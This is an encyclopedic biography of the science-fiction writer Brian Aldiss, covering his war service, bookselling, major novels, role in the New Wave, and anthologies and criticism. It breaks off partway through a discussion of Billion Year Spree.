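# Brian Aldiss: British science-fiction author, critic and anthologist

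## Army service, bookselling and the Oxford Mail, 1925–1969

Brian Wilson Aldiss (18 August 1925 – 19 August 2017) was an English novelist, short-story writer, critic and anthologist who worked mainly in science fiction. He wrote more than 100 books, including the novels *Non-Stop* and *Hothouse* and the Helliconia trilogy. His short story "Super-Toys Last All Summer Long" was the starting point for Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). He won the genre's two best-known awards, the Hugo, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote for, and the Nebula, which professional writers vote for. In the 1960s he was a leading figure in the New Wave, the movement that brought experimental literary technique into science fiction. *Brian Aldiss (1925-2017)*, the obituary in the trade magazine Locus, quoted the critic John Clute, who ranked him among the handful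 of most prolific authors of substance in the field "and perhaps its most exploratory". SF Encyclopedia's *Aldiss, Brian W* describes him as "the central man of letters of sf", aMphrase that covers his editing and criticism as well as his fiction.

Most of the detail about Aldiss's first thirty years comes from his own accounts. He wrote three volumes of autobiography, and in September 2014, when he was 89, the documentary maker Christopher Sykes recorded him at length for Web of Stories, an online archive of filmed reminiscences. The recordings are lively and often very funny, but they describe events from sixty or seventy years earlier, and some of the details are inaccurate.

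### School and the army

According to The Herald's obituary, *Influential science-fiction writer*, the Aldiss family ran a department store in Dereham, Norfolk, and lived above it. At four he was writing stories, which his mother bound in wallpaper. The *Chronology* on Aldiss's website lists his boarding schools as St Peter's Court at Bacton from 1933, Framlingham College in Suffolk from 1936 and West Buckland School in Devon from 1939. He disliked them but found an audience there. In a statement printed in the reference entry *Aldiss, Brian W. 1925–*, he recalled telling serial stories in the dormitory after lights-out, for about twenty minutes a night, and being caned whenever the housemaster caught him. In *My creative talent is rewarded*, Aldiss recounted writing an entire end-of-year concert for his house at West Buckland, with poems, songs and playlets.

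As a boy, Aldiss discovered the American pulp magazine *Astounding Science Fiction*. The British Council's *Brian Aldiss* lists other influences he named in his autobiography, including the magazine *Fantasy* and the novels of H. G. Wells, Olaf Stapledon and Robert Heinlein.

The army drafted Aldiss in September 1943, according to the *Chronology*, and both obituaries say he was a conscript. In *The end of childhood*, however, he recalled walking into a recruiting hut in Barnstaple and volunteering. The sergeant leafed through his book, suggested submarines, then said the Royal Signals didn't want anyone, and Aldiss asked for the Royal Signals. Both versions could be true if he signed up shortly before his call-up was due. He trained at the Norwich barracks where his father had trained in the First World War. Given a choice of postings, his friend Eddie Breeze chose Italy, where he was killed,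 and Aldiss chose India but ended up in Burma.

He sailed in August 1944 and served in Burma with the 2nd Division. In *The Royal Signals' lot in Burma*, Aldiss described the work of the Royal Signals, which handled the army's communications. A small crew with a Dodge truck sat between brigade, nearer the fighting, and division, further back, and relayed brigade's Morse messages to division. The men worked a three-day rotation of a day shift, a full night and a supposedly free day. He said that bands of starving Japanese soldiers attacked the truck more than once, and that the crew shot back with old Lee-Enfield rifles. He put his Morse speed at 60 to 80 words a minute, but champion operators of the period competed at around 75, so it's safer to conclude only that he was quick.

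In his next recording, *Encountering the wildlife of Burma*, Aldiss said the worst of it came near the River Chindwin. The unit would drop two men in the jungle at dusk with a radio set and collect them in the morning. One man worked the set for an hour while the other lay on the ground and tried to sleep, hearing a constant rustling that could have been birds, snakes or Japanese infantry.

After the Japanese surrender the army moved him to Sumatra, where he spent about a year, and then to Singapore and Hong Kong. He loved Sumatra, and in *How the British Army scuppered my plans for matrimony* he said he had at last felt he was doing something worthwhile there. He also said he had hoped to marry a Chinese woman and settle in Singapore, until his commanding officer learned that she was still married and threw him out of the office. His politics changed too. He remembered ordering breakfast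 at an Indian railway station and asked, "Was that what we were fighting for?" about the waiter, who clung to the outside of the moving train for 200 miles because he had to take the tray back.

Aldiss's account of why the British were in Sumatra is much less reliable. In *'Going Dutch' in Sumatra*, he described a deal with the Indonesians that let the British stay for five years "or whatever" if they kept the Dutch out, and a "little war" in which his side drove off Dutch landings. In fact, British and Indian troops occupied the main Sumatran towns from late 1945, largely to disarm the Japanese, and handed the towns to Dutch forces about a year later. They clashed mostly with Indonesian nationalists. Aldiss may well have seen some brush with the Dutch, and the soldiers' dislike of them sounds real enough, but he was a signaller at a small base and his story had been retold many times.

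### The bookshops and *The Brightfount Diaries*

Aldiss's troopship reached Liverpool in 1947. The men expected a band and found empty docks, with "not even the lowliest sergeant major", as he put it in *A dismal homecoming*. England struck him as run down and dead after the East. He went to his parents in Barnstaple, couldn't bear it, and after some quarrel with his father took a train to Oxford. He had no prospect of a university place, and said in Jonathan Sale's *My First Job* (2005) that he couldn't get a grant.

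Aldiss got a job at Sanders, a bookshop in the High Street. Frank Sanders asked him who his favourite living author was, warmly approved of his choice of the popular Scottish novelist Eric Linklater, and later admitted that he had never heard of Linklater. In *Gaining work experience in Oxford's bookshops*, Aldiss called Sanders untrustworthy but very funny, and credited the shop with teaching him about English artists, above all the caricaturists Gillray and Rowlandson. After two or three years he asked for a rise. Sanders offered him an extra pound, to be collected every Saturday evening without telling the other staff. Aldiss found this too underhand and left for Parkers, part of the Blackwell's business, where he worked on the antiquarian side.

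Aldiss got a kind of education at Parkers, where he handled first editions of Pope's *Dunciad* and Burton's *The Anatomy of Melancholy*. He told Sale that he felt "part of the machinery of the English language". The pay was poor and the working day could last until eight in the evening. Evelyn Waugh humiliated the assistants when he visited, John Betjeman came in to sell his review copies, and Dylan Thomas came in to borrow five pounds.

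The shop took *The Bookseller*, the book trade's weekly magazine, which Aldiss read every week and found terribly serious. He wrote to the editor to suggest a comic column. The editor asked for samples, and Aldiss wrote six about a fictional shop named Brightfount's, under the name Peter Pica (pica is a size of type). He took them to London, where the editor promised to run them if he found them funny, and soon wrote to tell him to go ahead. Aldiss gave this account in *Creating The Brightfount Diaries* (2014). In 2005 he had given Sale a slightly different motive, that the magazine was running a worthy series about the trade that ignored "the pale face of the bookseller's assistant". The two accounts are compatible, and the second probably better explains why the sketches worked, since they were about the people on the shop floor, where most of the magazine's readers had started.

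SNAC's *Aldiss, Brian*, a biographical note for his papers at Reading University, dates the column to 1954 and 1955. Aldiss wrote it at weekends. After about a year Faber and Faber, a highly respected London literary publisher, wrote to say that everyone there enjoyed the column and to ask whether he would turn it into a book, though he had submitted nothing. "There's the root of arrogance for you," Aldiss said. He asked for illustrations by Pearl Falconer, whose work he knew from women's magazines, and Faber agreed. *The Brightfount Diaries* came out in 1955. The shop where he worked gave it a whole window and sold every copy.

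### First stories and the Oxford Mail

He was also writing science fiction in the same months. His first published science-fiction story, "Criminal Record", appeared in July 1954 in *Science Fantasy*, a British magazine that John Carnell edited alongside the better-known *New Worlds*. In the story, a man buys what he thinks is a classical LP in an antique shop and discovers that it holds a glimpse of a future war fought across time against the Smoofs, misfits whom genetic engineers had reshaped to colonise Venus. The story ends as a Smoof approaches his flat. In *Brian Aldiss*, Darlington (2020) considers the ingredients standard for the magazines of the day but credits Aldiss for the slow discovery of what the record is and for the open ending.

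*The Observer*, a national Sunday newspaper, ran a competition for stories set in the year 2500, printed the entries under pseudonyms and let its readers vote. Aldiss's "Not for an Age" appeared on 9 January 1955 as by "Arch Mendicant". Locus says it won first prize, and SF Encyclopedia says third. Third is more likely, because the encyclopedia also gives the date, pseudonym and voting method, and later accounts tend to exaggerate a winner's place.

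Faber, pleased with *The Brightfount Diaries*, asked what else he had. Aldiss confessed to the science fiction, and it turned out that several senior people at the firm were fans. So his second book was *Space, Time and Nathaniel* (1957), a collection of fourteen stories that included "Not for an Age" and others from *New Worlds*. Few British writers of magazine science fiction had a hardback publisher of that standing so early, and he had got his through jokes about bookselling. (He had also written a conventional novel of about 80,000 words, *Shouting Down a Cliff*, which he judged too amateurish to send out.)

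He left the book trade in 1956, when writing was bringing in about as much as his low wage from the shop. Soon afterwards he became literary editor of the *Oxford Mail*, the city's daily newspaper. The Herald gives his starting year as 1956, the *Chronology* as 1957, and Locus and the British Council as 1958. The Herald seems to have confused his leaving the book trade with his joining the newspaper, and 1957 is more credible because it comes from Aldiss's own website. The sources that give an end date agree that he left the job in 1969.

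A literary editor runs a newspaper's book pages, choosing the books and their reviewers. Neither Locus nor The Herald gives Aldiss's salary or hours, but the job must have left him a good deal of time. The *Chronology* lists a dozen novels between 1958 and 1969 and his hundredth published short story in 1962, and he spent six months of 1964 travelling in Yugoslavia for a travel book. Having that much time would also explain how he could be a "full-time writer" from 1956 and a newspaper editor for most of the years that followed. The income was presumably steady, unlike income from magazine fiction. He also met his second wife, Margaret Manson, through the paper, where she was the editor's secretary. She published the first bibliography of his work in 1962, and they married in 1965.

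### The war in his fiction

Aldiss waited more than twenty years to write directly about the army. By the end of the 1960s, according to his early critic Richard Mathews, he felt that he had "written himself out of science fiction", and he turned to what he called ordinary fiction. He wrote three comic novels about Horatio Stubbs. *The Hand-Reared Boy* (1970) covers Stubbs's sexual education at boarding school, *A Soldier Erect* (1971) takes him to India and Burma, and *A Rude Awakening* (1978) takes him to Sumatra. The series follows Aldiss's own route fairly closely.

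The first two books topped the British best-seller lists, no doubt helped by their frankness about sex, which also put some reviewers off. The responses collected in *Aldiss, Brian W. 1925–* are divided over this frankness. Martin Levin, in the *New York Times Book Review*, had little patience with Stubbs's whoring but thought that Aldiss "brings to life this long-dead war". Paul Fussell, a historian of how soldiers write about war, was more generous in *Wartime* (1989). He thought the trilogy "the most clear-sighted view, necessarily comic", though not the best writing to come out of the war. Aldiss used the material again in *Forgotten Life* (1988), where an Oxford psychoanalyst reads his dead brother's journals of Burma and Sumatra.

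Aldiss's time in the East had influenced his science fiction much earlier. He traced the continent-wide tree of *Hothouse* (1962) to a huge banyan, its branches propped on forked posts, that he saw in the Calcutta botanical gardens while in the army. The British Council profile points instead to the jungles where he served. The banyan is the firmer link because he named it himself, but lying awake in the jungle undergrowth could also have inspired the novel's vegetation.

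### The autobiographies and the journals

*Bury My Heart at W. H. Smith's* (1990), named after the British chain of newsagents and bookshops, is about the trade of writing. It consists largely of anecdotes about Aldiss's career, friends and travels, and the reviewer David V. Barrett found it less about Aldiss than about "what writing has meant to him". *The Twinkling of an Eye* (1998) is a full autobiography, covering his childhood, army service, bookselling, the collapse of his first marriage and the poverty that followed, a mental breakdown, his newspaper work and the New Wave. The third volume, *When the Feast Is Finished* (1999), is about Margaret's last illness and death.

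*The Twinkling of an Eye* is the obvious source for this period, especially for the psychological effects of the war, but it is hard to take dates from. *Publishers Weekly* noted that it abandons linear chronology for something "more Proustian", and *Booklist* praised its "decent reticence about certain colleagues", which means that Aldiss left things out. Everything he said about himself needs the same caution. He remembered going to boarding school at five, for instance, but the *Chronology* lists no school before 1933, when he was at least seven. He knew his memory was fallible, and after describing a large black animal that walked into his tent near Shwebo and stared at him, he added that he wasn't sure his memory of its size and colour was "to be trusted". He is a good witness to how things felt and what people were like to work for, but a poor one on numbers, dates and the wider war.

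A biographer can check some of this against Aldiss's papers. He kept a handwritten, illustrated journal, which had reached volume 79 by 2014, and said in *My journals in the Bodleian Library* that the Bodleian, Oxford University's main library, wanted the whole set. The Bodleian holds a substantial archive of his papers. The University of Liverpool has another, with manuscripts and typescripts from 1943, the year he joined the army, to 1995, according to Archives Hub's *Visions of the Future*. Reading has notes, typescripts and proofs from 1966 onwards.

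## The novels and the New Wave

Aldiss wrote 41 novels, according to Foster's *Ninety-Nine Novels* (2024), and they vary greatly in kind and quality. His reputation in science fiction rests mainly on five novels published between 1958 and 1969 and on the Helliconia trilogy of the 1980s.

### *Non-Stop* and *Hothouse*

Aldiss wrote *Non-Stop* (1958), his first science-fiction novel, in response to Robert Heinlein's story "Common Sense" (1941). Heinlein's story takes place on a generation starship, which travels so slowly that many generations live and die on the voyage, and most of the people aboard no longer know that they are on a ship. In August 2000 Aldiss told Locus that it was a good story "but bereft of any human feelings". He wanted to write about people imprisoned on such a ship and include the feelings he found missing. He had thought as a young man that he could do it better than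 Heinlein, but in old age he claimed only to have done it differently.

He wrote it first as a novelette, which John Carnell ran in *Science Fantasy* in 1956. According to the University of Liverpool's *Green Fictions*, an online exhibition drawn from its Aldiss archive, Carnell encouraged him to expand it, and Aldiss dedicated the novel to Carnell. The hero, Roy Complain, is a hunter in a small tribe. He lives in corridors choked with "ponics", plants that have spread from the ship's food laboratories, and sets out with a scheming priest to find the Control Room, which most people consider a myth. He discovers first that his world is a ship. Much later he learns that the voyage ended generations ago and that the ship is circling Earth. Its people have become small and short-lived, and the authorities on Earth have kept them aboard. (The American publisher called the book *Starship*, which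 gave away the first discovery on the cover.)

Stories of this kind usually treat the discovery as a triumph, but as Sleight (2009) points out in *Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Complain might well have been happier not knowing. The critic Paul Kincaid, whose study of Aldiss came out in 2022, claimed in Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Paul Kincaid* (2021) that the novel destroyed both the Heinlein type of space adventure and the complacency of postwar Britain. He overstated its effect, since both easily survived, but he is right that the novel gets its force from the passengers' condition. They have shrunk through no fault of their own and can't go home.

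*Hothouse* (1962) is a fix-up, a novel assembled from stories first published separately. Its five novelettes ran in the American *Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in 1961 and jointly won the 1962 Hugo for short fiction. In the far future, the Sun has grown hotter and is close to exploding. The Earth keeps one face towards it, and a single banyan tree covers the land on the daylight side. Almost everything that moves is a plant, nearly always a predatory one. The remaining humans are small, green and not very curious, and they respond to a death among them by saying "It is the way" and carrying on.

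A boy called Gren is too stubborn for his group, which throws him out. A morel, an intelligent fungus, drops onto his head, sends feelers into his brain and begins to think for him. It works out from his buried memories that human intelligence came from morels living inside our ancestors' skulls. When the Sun's radiation killed those morels, people went back to being animals. Gren eventually gets free of the fungus. The others finally leave the dying Earth for deep space aboard a traverser, a mile-long vegetable spider, but Gren climbs down into the leaves and stays, reasoning that the end won't come in his lifetime or his grandchildren's.

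Manlove (1986), in *Science Fiction*, examined *Hothouse* in detail and found that it only half supports being read as a story of growing up. Gren is wilful at both the start and the end, and he works out how to free his companions from a carnivorous tree before the morel ever touches him. Manlove thought the book worked through its images instead, and the best example is the stalker, a ridiculous plant in which every part nonetheless has a biological purpose. It has six flowers on one root, and pollination makes each flower shoot upwards on a spring that hardens into a leg. The six seed cases then fuse into a body, and the whole plant wades across the sea to look for empty ground.

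The astronomy is harder to defend. The traversers spin webs between the Earth and the Moon, and SF Encyclopedia lists the American writer James Blish among those who criticised the book as scientifically implausible. The objection is sound, because the webs would hold only if the Moon stayed above one spot on the Earth. Since this Earth turns once a year, the Moon would also have to take a year to complete its orbit. That would put it several times farther away than it is now, where the Sun's gravity would pull it loose. The encyclopedia calls such criticism useless against a book like this one, and The Wertzone (2009), a review blog, says the book is deliberately not hard science fiction, the kind that tries to keep to known physics. This defence mostly succeeds, because nothing in the plot depends on a calculation. It also helps that Aldiss worked out the plants with great care, though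 he was careless about the astronomy.

### *Greybeard*

*Greybeard* (1964), which has hardly any invented creatures, is set in 2029, when the youngest people alive are about fifty. Algernon Timberlane, known as Greybeard, is one of them. When stoats overrun their village, he and his wife Martha take a boat down the Thames with a few elderly neighbours. Flashbacks describe the martial law, famine and disease that followed when births stopped. The journey has no great purpose, and the characters bicker, fall for quacks, and watch the woods and marshes spread back over the Thames Valley.

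Sources disagree about what made everyone sterile in *Greybeard*. SF Encyclopedia attributes it to an accident with biological weapons, which is almost certainly wrong. *Infertility in Science Fiction as a Consequence of Warfare* (Grech, Thake-Vassallo and Callus, 2011) follows the novel's own explanation, in which both sides in the Cold War test nuclear bombs in orbit. The explosions disturb the Van Allen belts, the zones of charged particles around the Earth. The belts contract twice in quick succession and drench the surface in radiation. Mintz's *Greybeard* (2019) and HiLobrow's *New Wave Sci-Fi 75 (73)* (2019) also describe nuclear tests, and HiLobrow dates the accident to 1981.

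The physics is doubtful, since the atmosphere would stop most of those particles, but people did fear nuclear tests, and the United States had exploded nuclear weapons at very high altitude in 1958 and 1962. LabLit, a website about science in fiction, connects the novel with the campaign for nuclear disarmament and with public alarm about strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's bodies. Aldiss also had a private reason to imagine a world without children, because his first marriage was ending and he was living apart from his own children. Kincaid points out that Aldiss wrote his only novel about a long and happy marriage just after that, when he thought he might never see his children again.

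A few children appear at the end, so the book isn't quite as bleak as its premise. SF Encyclopedia and Kincaid both say it may be his best novel. But it was an odd book to follow *Hothouse*, and it did poorly in America, where, the encyclopedia says, its grimness "won few friends".

### The New Wave and the experimental novels

HiLobrow reports that Michael Moorcock called *Greybeard* one of the first British New Wave novels. The British New Wave is usually dated from 1964, when Moorcock took over *New Worlds* from Carnell. According to Kincaid's definition, the writers around the magazine turned against the British catastrophe story and the American space adventure. They wrote about the present day and about what J. G. Ballard called "inner space", meaning the mind, and they borrowed decades-old modernist techniques such as unreliable narrators and stream of consciousness. The American New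 Wave started a couple of years later. Its writers cared less about technique and mostly wanted to bring sex, drugs and politics into a genre that had avoided them. Harlan Ellison's anthology *Dangerous Visions* (1967) was its typical book.

*Report on Probability A* fits the British definition very well, but Aldiss wrote it in 1962, before the movement existed. Publishers rejected it. *New Worlds* printed a short version in March 1967, and the book came out in 1968. Three men, called only G, S and C, live in the outbuildings around the house of their former employer, Mr Mary, and watch its windows, mainly for his wife. People in another universe are reading a report about the men and trying to decide what it means, while others are watching those readers.

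Aldiss took his method from the French "anti-novelists" of the 1950s, such as Alain Robbe-Grillet, who described objects and positions in minute detail and left out plot and motive. He added a science-fiction reason for the method. The prose is flat and exhaustive because it is a report by someone who doesn't know which details matter. The reader, like the watchers, doesn't know either. Kincaid thought the book terrible on first reading and brilliant on the second, which is a problem because most people will read it only once. Kincaid now considers it essential, though "not really science fiction".

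Aldiss liked to say he wrote it as a thank-you to the fans who gave *Hothouse* the Hugo. In the University of Illinois Press's *Q&A with Paul Kincaid, Author of Brian W. Aldiss*, Kincaid says this can't be true, because a publisher had rejected the first version before *Hothouse* won.

*Barefoot in the Head* (1969) is another fix-up, made from what Aldiss called the Acid-Head War stories. An enemy has bombed Europe with hallucinogenic drugs, and nobody who breathes the air can be sure what is real. Colin Charteris drives through the wreckage and acquires followers, who take him for a messiah. The early pages are in fairly ordinary English. As the drug takes hold, the sentences fill with puns and half-words, in a style that critics compare to James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, and poems and typographical games interrupt the story. The language deteriorates along with Charteris's mind, where a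 conventional novel would have told the reader he was going mad, and there is no sane narrator or character left to explain what is happening.

The cost is obvious, since a reader who can't follow the sentences can't follow Charteris either. Kincaid says that the language "loses me every time", but still suggests the book as the place to start for anyone who wants a sense of the New Wave. Sleight thinks it reads now as an epitaph on the 1960s, more tied to its moment than most of Aldiss's work. (Some of the pieces in it credit a collaborator. According to Kincaid, the collaborators were Aldiss under other names.)

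### Whether Aldiss belonged

The case for including Aldiss in the New Wave begins with his work in *New Worlds*, which published *Report on Probability A*, Acid-Head War stories and, at the end of 1967, his time-travel novel *An Age*. The magazine also published "The Girl and the Robot with Flowers" (1965), about an Oxford science-fiction writer and the story he is trying to write. Kincaid considers it Aldiss's best story and a wonderful account of the thinking behind the New Wave. The American critic Algis Budrys listed Aldiss among the movement's leaders at the time, and Kincaid puts him with Ballard and Moorcock in the "triumvirate" that set its tone.

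In 1967 the Arts Council, which distributes public funds to the arts in Britain, gave *New Worlds* a grant. SF Encyclopedia says that Aldiss was instrumental in getting it and that it kept the magazine alive for a few years. While writing his book, Kincaid came across an account of the Arts Council's early days that convinced him the story "wasn't quite the way it is always presented", though he doesn't explain in the Q&A what was different. Aldiss probably helped to get the grant, but it isn't clear how much.

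However, SF Encyclopedia says he was never fully at ease with the magazine's devotion to Ballard's idea of what science fiction should be. He was older than most of the others, turning forty in 1965, and he wore suits and listened to classical music. According to Kincaid, he took almost no part in the editorial free-for-alls at Ladbroke Grove, in west London, and he loudly opposed the old forms of science fiction while often writing in them. Aldiss said in the Locus interview that he had been part of the New Wave, "although I didn't fit in there either!" That remark shouldn't count for much, since he was joking while enjoying a lifetime award from the American establishment, and he liked to present himself as an outsider everywhere.

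Kincaid says that Aldiss was integral to the New Wave without being part of it. That fits if the New Wave means a social circle. If it means a way of writing, then *Report* and *Barefoot in the Head* are as New Wave as anything in the magazine, and Aldiss had reached that way of writing on his own two years before Moorcock became editor. *Non-Stop* and *Hothouse* are earlier and belong to an older tradition, which they subvert.

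### *Life in the West* and the mainstream novels

After *Barefoot in the Head*, Aldiss turned to the comic army novels about Horatio Stubbs. He and some earlier critics described this as a break with science fiction, and said he rediscovered the genre only by writing its history. Kincaid disagrees, because Aldiss wrote many science-fiction stories in those years and edited anthologies with his friend Harry Harrison.

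His most serious attempt at a mainstream reputation was the Squire Quartet: *Life in the West* (1980), *Forgotten Life* (1988), *Remembrance Day* (1993) and *Somewhere East of Life* (1994). In the first, the filmmaker Thomas Squire attends an academic conference to present a documentary series. He talks a great deal with the other guests while his marriage falls apart, and recalls a damaged childhood and some violent years as a British agent in Yugoslavia. Anthony Burgess included the novel in *Ninety-Nine Novels* (1984), his selection of the best fiction in English since 1939, and called it "a rich book, not afraid of thought".

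*Life in the West* had done less well than Aldiss hoped. The preface to *Helliconia Spring* is a letter to his son Clive, which Kincaid summarises as an account of how much Aldiss had put into the earlier book and how, when it disappointed him, he turned his efforts to Helliconia.

### The Helliconia trilogy

*Helliconia Spring* (1982), *Helliconia Summer* (1983) and *Helliconia Winter* (1985) are about a planet with two suns. Helliconia orbits Batalix, a star slightly dimmer than our Sun, in about seventeen months. Batalix follows a long elliptical orbit around Freyr, a huge white star. Each of these orbits takes 2,592 Earth years, a period Aldiss called the Great Year.

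In *Helliconia*, Renk (2021) built a computer simulation of the system. It gives Freyr 14.8 times the Sun's mass and Batalix 0.96 times, and sets half the length of the orbital ellipse at 473 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun). With an eccentricity of 0.50, the distance between the two stars varies from about 237 to 710 AU. The figures are consistent. By Kepler's third law, the period in years is the square root of 473³ / (14.8 + 0.96), which is 2,591.

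The heat a planet receives from a star falls with the square of its distance, so Helliconia gets nine times as much from Freyr at the closest point as at the farthest. If Freyr is as bright as 60,000 Suns, the figure Renk used, then at the closest point it gives Helliconia roughly as much heat as the Earth gets from the Sun, in addition to what Batalix supplies. At the farthest point, most of the heat comes from Batalix, and the planet freezes. Helliconia also moves slowest when it is farthest from Freyr, which makes the winter longer than the summer. The University of Glasgow's *Brian Aldiss, Helliconia*, a historian's reading of the trilogy, puts the winter at 800 years and the summer at 400.

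Two intelligent species share the planet: humans and the phagors, who look something like cattle and thrive in the cold. *Spring* opens at the end of the long winter, when most humans live in bands of twenty or thirty and phagors kill or enslave them. As the ice retreats, a few larger settlements expand and a plague sweeps through. *Summer* is set about 600 years later. Humans now have kingdoms, a powerful church and gunpowder, and they have begun to exterminate the phagors, but religious schism and the new weapons are also breaking up their states. By *Winter*, eight centuries after that, the harvests are failing and the phagors are coming back.

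One virus causes two epidemics of plague in each Great Year. In spring it kills a large part of the population and leaves the survivors thin, which suits the coming heat. Before winter it returns and leaves them heavy, which suits the cold. The people of *Winter* treat the plague as a disaster and their rulers try to stop it by force, but humans couldn't survive the change of season without it. In the Glasgow reading, the way societies respond to the climate and the disease is a greater danger than either. In Renk's account, each civilisation collapses before it can develop the technology to get through a winter, and the next has to start again.

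The space station Avernus orbits Helliconia, and its crew records everything and sends it to Earth, where it becomes mass entertainment. Sleight connects the station with Aldiss's habit, throughout his fiction, of setting an all-seeing view beside characters who can see very little. No one on Helliconia lives long enough to experience a whole season. In an essay quoted in tommoody.us' *Aldiss on the Helliconia books* (2007), Aldiss said the original idea was a world where "all one's life might pass in spring, say, or in the winter".

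SF Encyclopedia's *Great Year* lists several earlier works with long seasons, including Ursula K. Le Guin's *Planet of Exile* (1966), whose world takes sixty Earth years to orbit its sun. Aldiss made the period long enough for whole civilisations to rise and fall, and he tried to get the science right. According to the University of Liverpool's *Planetary Organisms*, he consulted the planetary geologist Peter Cattermole and the astronomer Iain Nicolson. He also drew on James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, which holds that a planet and its life regulate themselves like a single organism. In one letter, which got Lovelock's name wrong, he asked Nicolson to approve the Gaia part of his argument.

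*Helliconia Spring* won the John W. Campbell Memorial Award, and SF Encyclopedia places the trilogy "unassailably at the heart of modern sf". Kincaid is less impressed. He thinks that the first two volumes are ponderous, that Aldiss lost control of them, and that the trilogy came together only in the third, *Helliconia Winter*. He considers *Winter* Aldiss's last science-fiction book of any real worth, written at the exact midpoint of a sixty-year career.

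### His standing among critics

Kincaid's *Brian W. Aldiss* (2022) was the first book-length study of Aldiss in about 35 years. The neglect is odd for such a prominent writer, and the University of Liverpool's *Perhaps, one day…* suggests that his work is so varied that critics have found it hard to grasp as a whole.

According to *Alvaro Zinos-Amaro Reviews Brian W. Aldiss by Paul Kincaid*, Kincaid's book argues that Aldiss's work is full of "contrasts and contradictions". Kincaid traces much of the fiction to the contrast between the colour and sexual freedom Aldiss found in the East as a soldier and the drabness of the Britain he came home to. In a passage that Agarwal quotes in *Brian W. Aldiss by Paul Kincaid*, Kincaid observes that many of the stories attack colonialism, yet still treat the East as a place of warmth and easy sex for the Westerner. Aldiss also enjoyed science fiction's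 reputation as a rebel's genre while carefully listing his establishment posts. The contradiction that matters most for his standing is the uneven quality of his work. Kincaid says that brilliant books came immediately before "achingly bad" ones, and that Aldiss may not have been able to tell the difference.

The publisher and literary historian Kate Macdonald, reviewing Kincaid's study for Strange Horizons, concluded that he had assessed Aldiss thoroughly and found almost all of his work lacking. She had hoped for reasons to return to Aldiss but was repelled, above all by his treatment of women in his fiction and his life. She also complained that Kincaid calls Helliconia a masterpiece without making clear why. Agarwal, however, went straight back to Aldiss's novels after reading the study. *Brian W. Aldiss, by Paul Kincaid*, a post on the blog From the Heart of Europe, is more favourable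 to the earlier books than Kincaid is, but accepts that little of the later fiction matches them.

Macdonald is right about the proportions. Kincaid thinks that of Aldiss's eighty or more books, "perhaps ten or a dozen" will or should survive. But her summary makes Kincaid sound more hostile than he is. He also calls Aldiss a colossus, and told the Science Fiction Book Club that Aldiss "changed science fiction", which he would say of very few writers. He compares Aldiss with H. G. Wells, whose reputation in the genre rests, by Kincaid's count, on about five books.

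The SF Encyclopedia rates Aldiss much more highly, describing him as a dominant figure in British and world science fiction for sixty years, though it calls several of the novels minor or unsuccessful and the later story collections uneven. Burgess's praise was for a mainstream novel, so it doesn't help settle how good the science fiction is. The critics agree much more closely on which books should last. Kincaid's list includes *Non-Stop*, *Hothouse* and *Greybeard*, which also get the encyclopedia's highest praise. The critics disagree mainly over how much of Helliconia belongs with them.

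## Anthologies, criticism and honours

Aldiss edited about thirty anthologies, most of them between 1961 and 1978. He was also writing his best-known novels for much of that time. The reading he did for the anthologies must have helped him write his history of the genre.

### The anthologies

*Penguin Science Fiction* (1961) contained twelve stories and an introduction by Aldiss, and cost three shillings and sixpence. The collectors' database 45worlds lists five reprints by 1966. *More Penguin Science Fiction* (1963) and *Yet More Penguin Science Fiction* (1964) followed, and Penguin combined all three in an omnibus in 1973. Penguin was Britain's best-known paperback publisher and sold to the general public, so these books could reach people who would never have bought a science-fiction magazine like *New Worlds*.

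Aldiss and the American writer Harry Harrison edited an annual anthology of the year's science fiction stories, which ran to nine volumes between 1968 and 1976. In Britain most of them were Sphere paperbacks called *The Year's Best Science Fiction*, while in the United States they were hardbacks called *Best SF*. SF Encyclopedia records cuts to either the British or the American edition in four of the nine years.

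In the 1970s Aldiss turned to older adventure stories with *Space Opera* and *Space Odysseys* (both 1974), *Evil Earths* (1975), *Galactic Empires* (1976) and *Perilous Planets* (1978). Four of the five have the subtitle "An Anthology of Way-Back-When Futures", which suggests that he meant them both for older fans who missed such stories and for younger ones who had never seen the magazines. He and Harrison also edited three *Decade* volumes, which cover the genre more systematically, from the 1940s to the 1960s.

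Aldiss and Harrison's most inventive anthology was *Farewell, Fantastic Venus!* (1968). Space probes had recently shown that Venus was far too hot for the swamps and jungles writers had imagined. The anthology collected fiction about this imagined Venus, including work by Edgar Rice Burroughs, C. S. Lewis and Olaf Stapledon, alongside astronomers' speculations and newspaper science reports.

Aldiss also invented the "mini-saga", a story of exactly fifty words, and persuaded *The Daily Telegraph* to run a competition for them in 1982. According to SF Encyclopedia, the competition received about 33,000 entries. He edited the first book of mini-sagas in 1985.

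### *SF Horizons*

In 1964 Aldiss and Harrison started *SF Horizons*, a journal of science-fiction criticism, with Tom Boardman as business manager. It ran for two issues of 64 pages each, dated Spring 1964 and Winter 1965. The first included a three-way conversation between Aldiss, C. S. Lewis and Kingsley Amis, and "Judgement at Jonbar", Aldiss's long essay on Jack Williamson's pulp serial *The Legion of Time* (1938). The second included an interview with William S. Burroughs. Aldiss also contributed other pieces under the name C. C. Shackleton.

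The SF Encyclopedia entry *SF Horizons* describes the journal as "literate, quirky, caustic and short-lived", and explains that it appeared several years before there were enough readers for it. *SF Horizons*, a page on Aldiss's website, claims that it became the benchmark for the critical journals of the next thirty years. That is a large claim for a journal that totalled 128 pages and had few readers until an American publisher reprinted it in 1975. But in it Aldiss read a pulp serial as closely as critics read serious novels, and nine years later he did the same for the whole genre.

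### The argument of *Billion Year Spree*

Aldiss wrote *Billion Year Spree* (1973) without any funding and largely from the books on his own shelves. Times Higher Education's *The Canon* (2010) quotes his hope that it would replace "some of the sillier theories of SF then floating about". By his account, some critics traced the genre to an American magazine of the 1920s and others to Homer, and often they were the same critics. (The book also contains a footnote in praise of the film director Stanley Kubrick, which Kubrick noticed.)

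*Trillion Year Spree* (Aldiss and Wingrove, 1986), the later, expanded edition, has the fullest version of the argument. It defines science fiction as "the search for a definition of mankind and his status in the universe" that will hold up in our "advanced but confused state of knowledge". The search is "characteristically cast in the Gothic or post-Gothic mode". Aldiss thought this was the only definition that covered both what the stories are about and what form they take. He also had a shorter version, "Hubris clobbered by nemesis".

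Aldiss's first premise is that science fiction deals with power, literal or metaphorical. The genre could hardly have existed until people had a source of power faster than a horse and more reliable than the wind, so it began in the Industrial Revolution.

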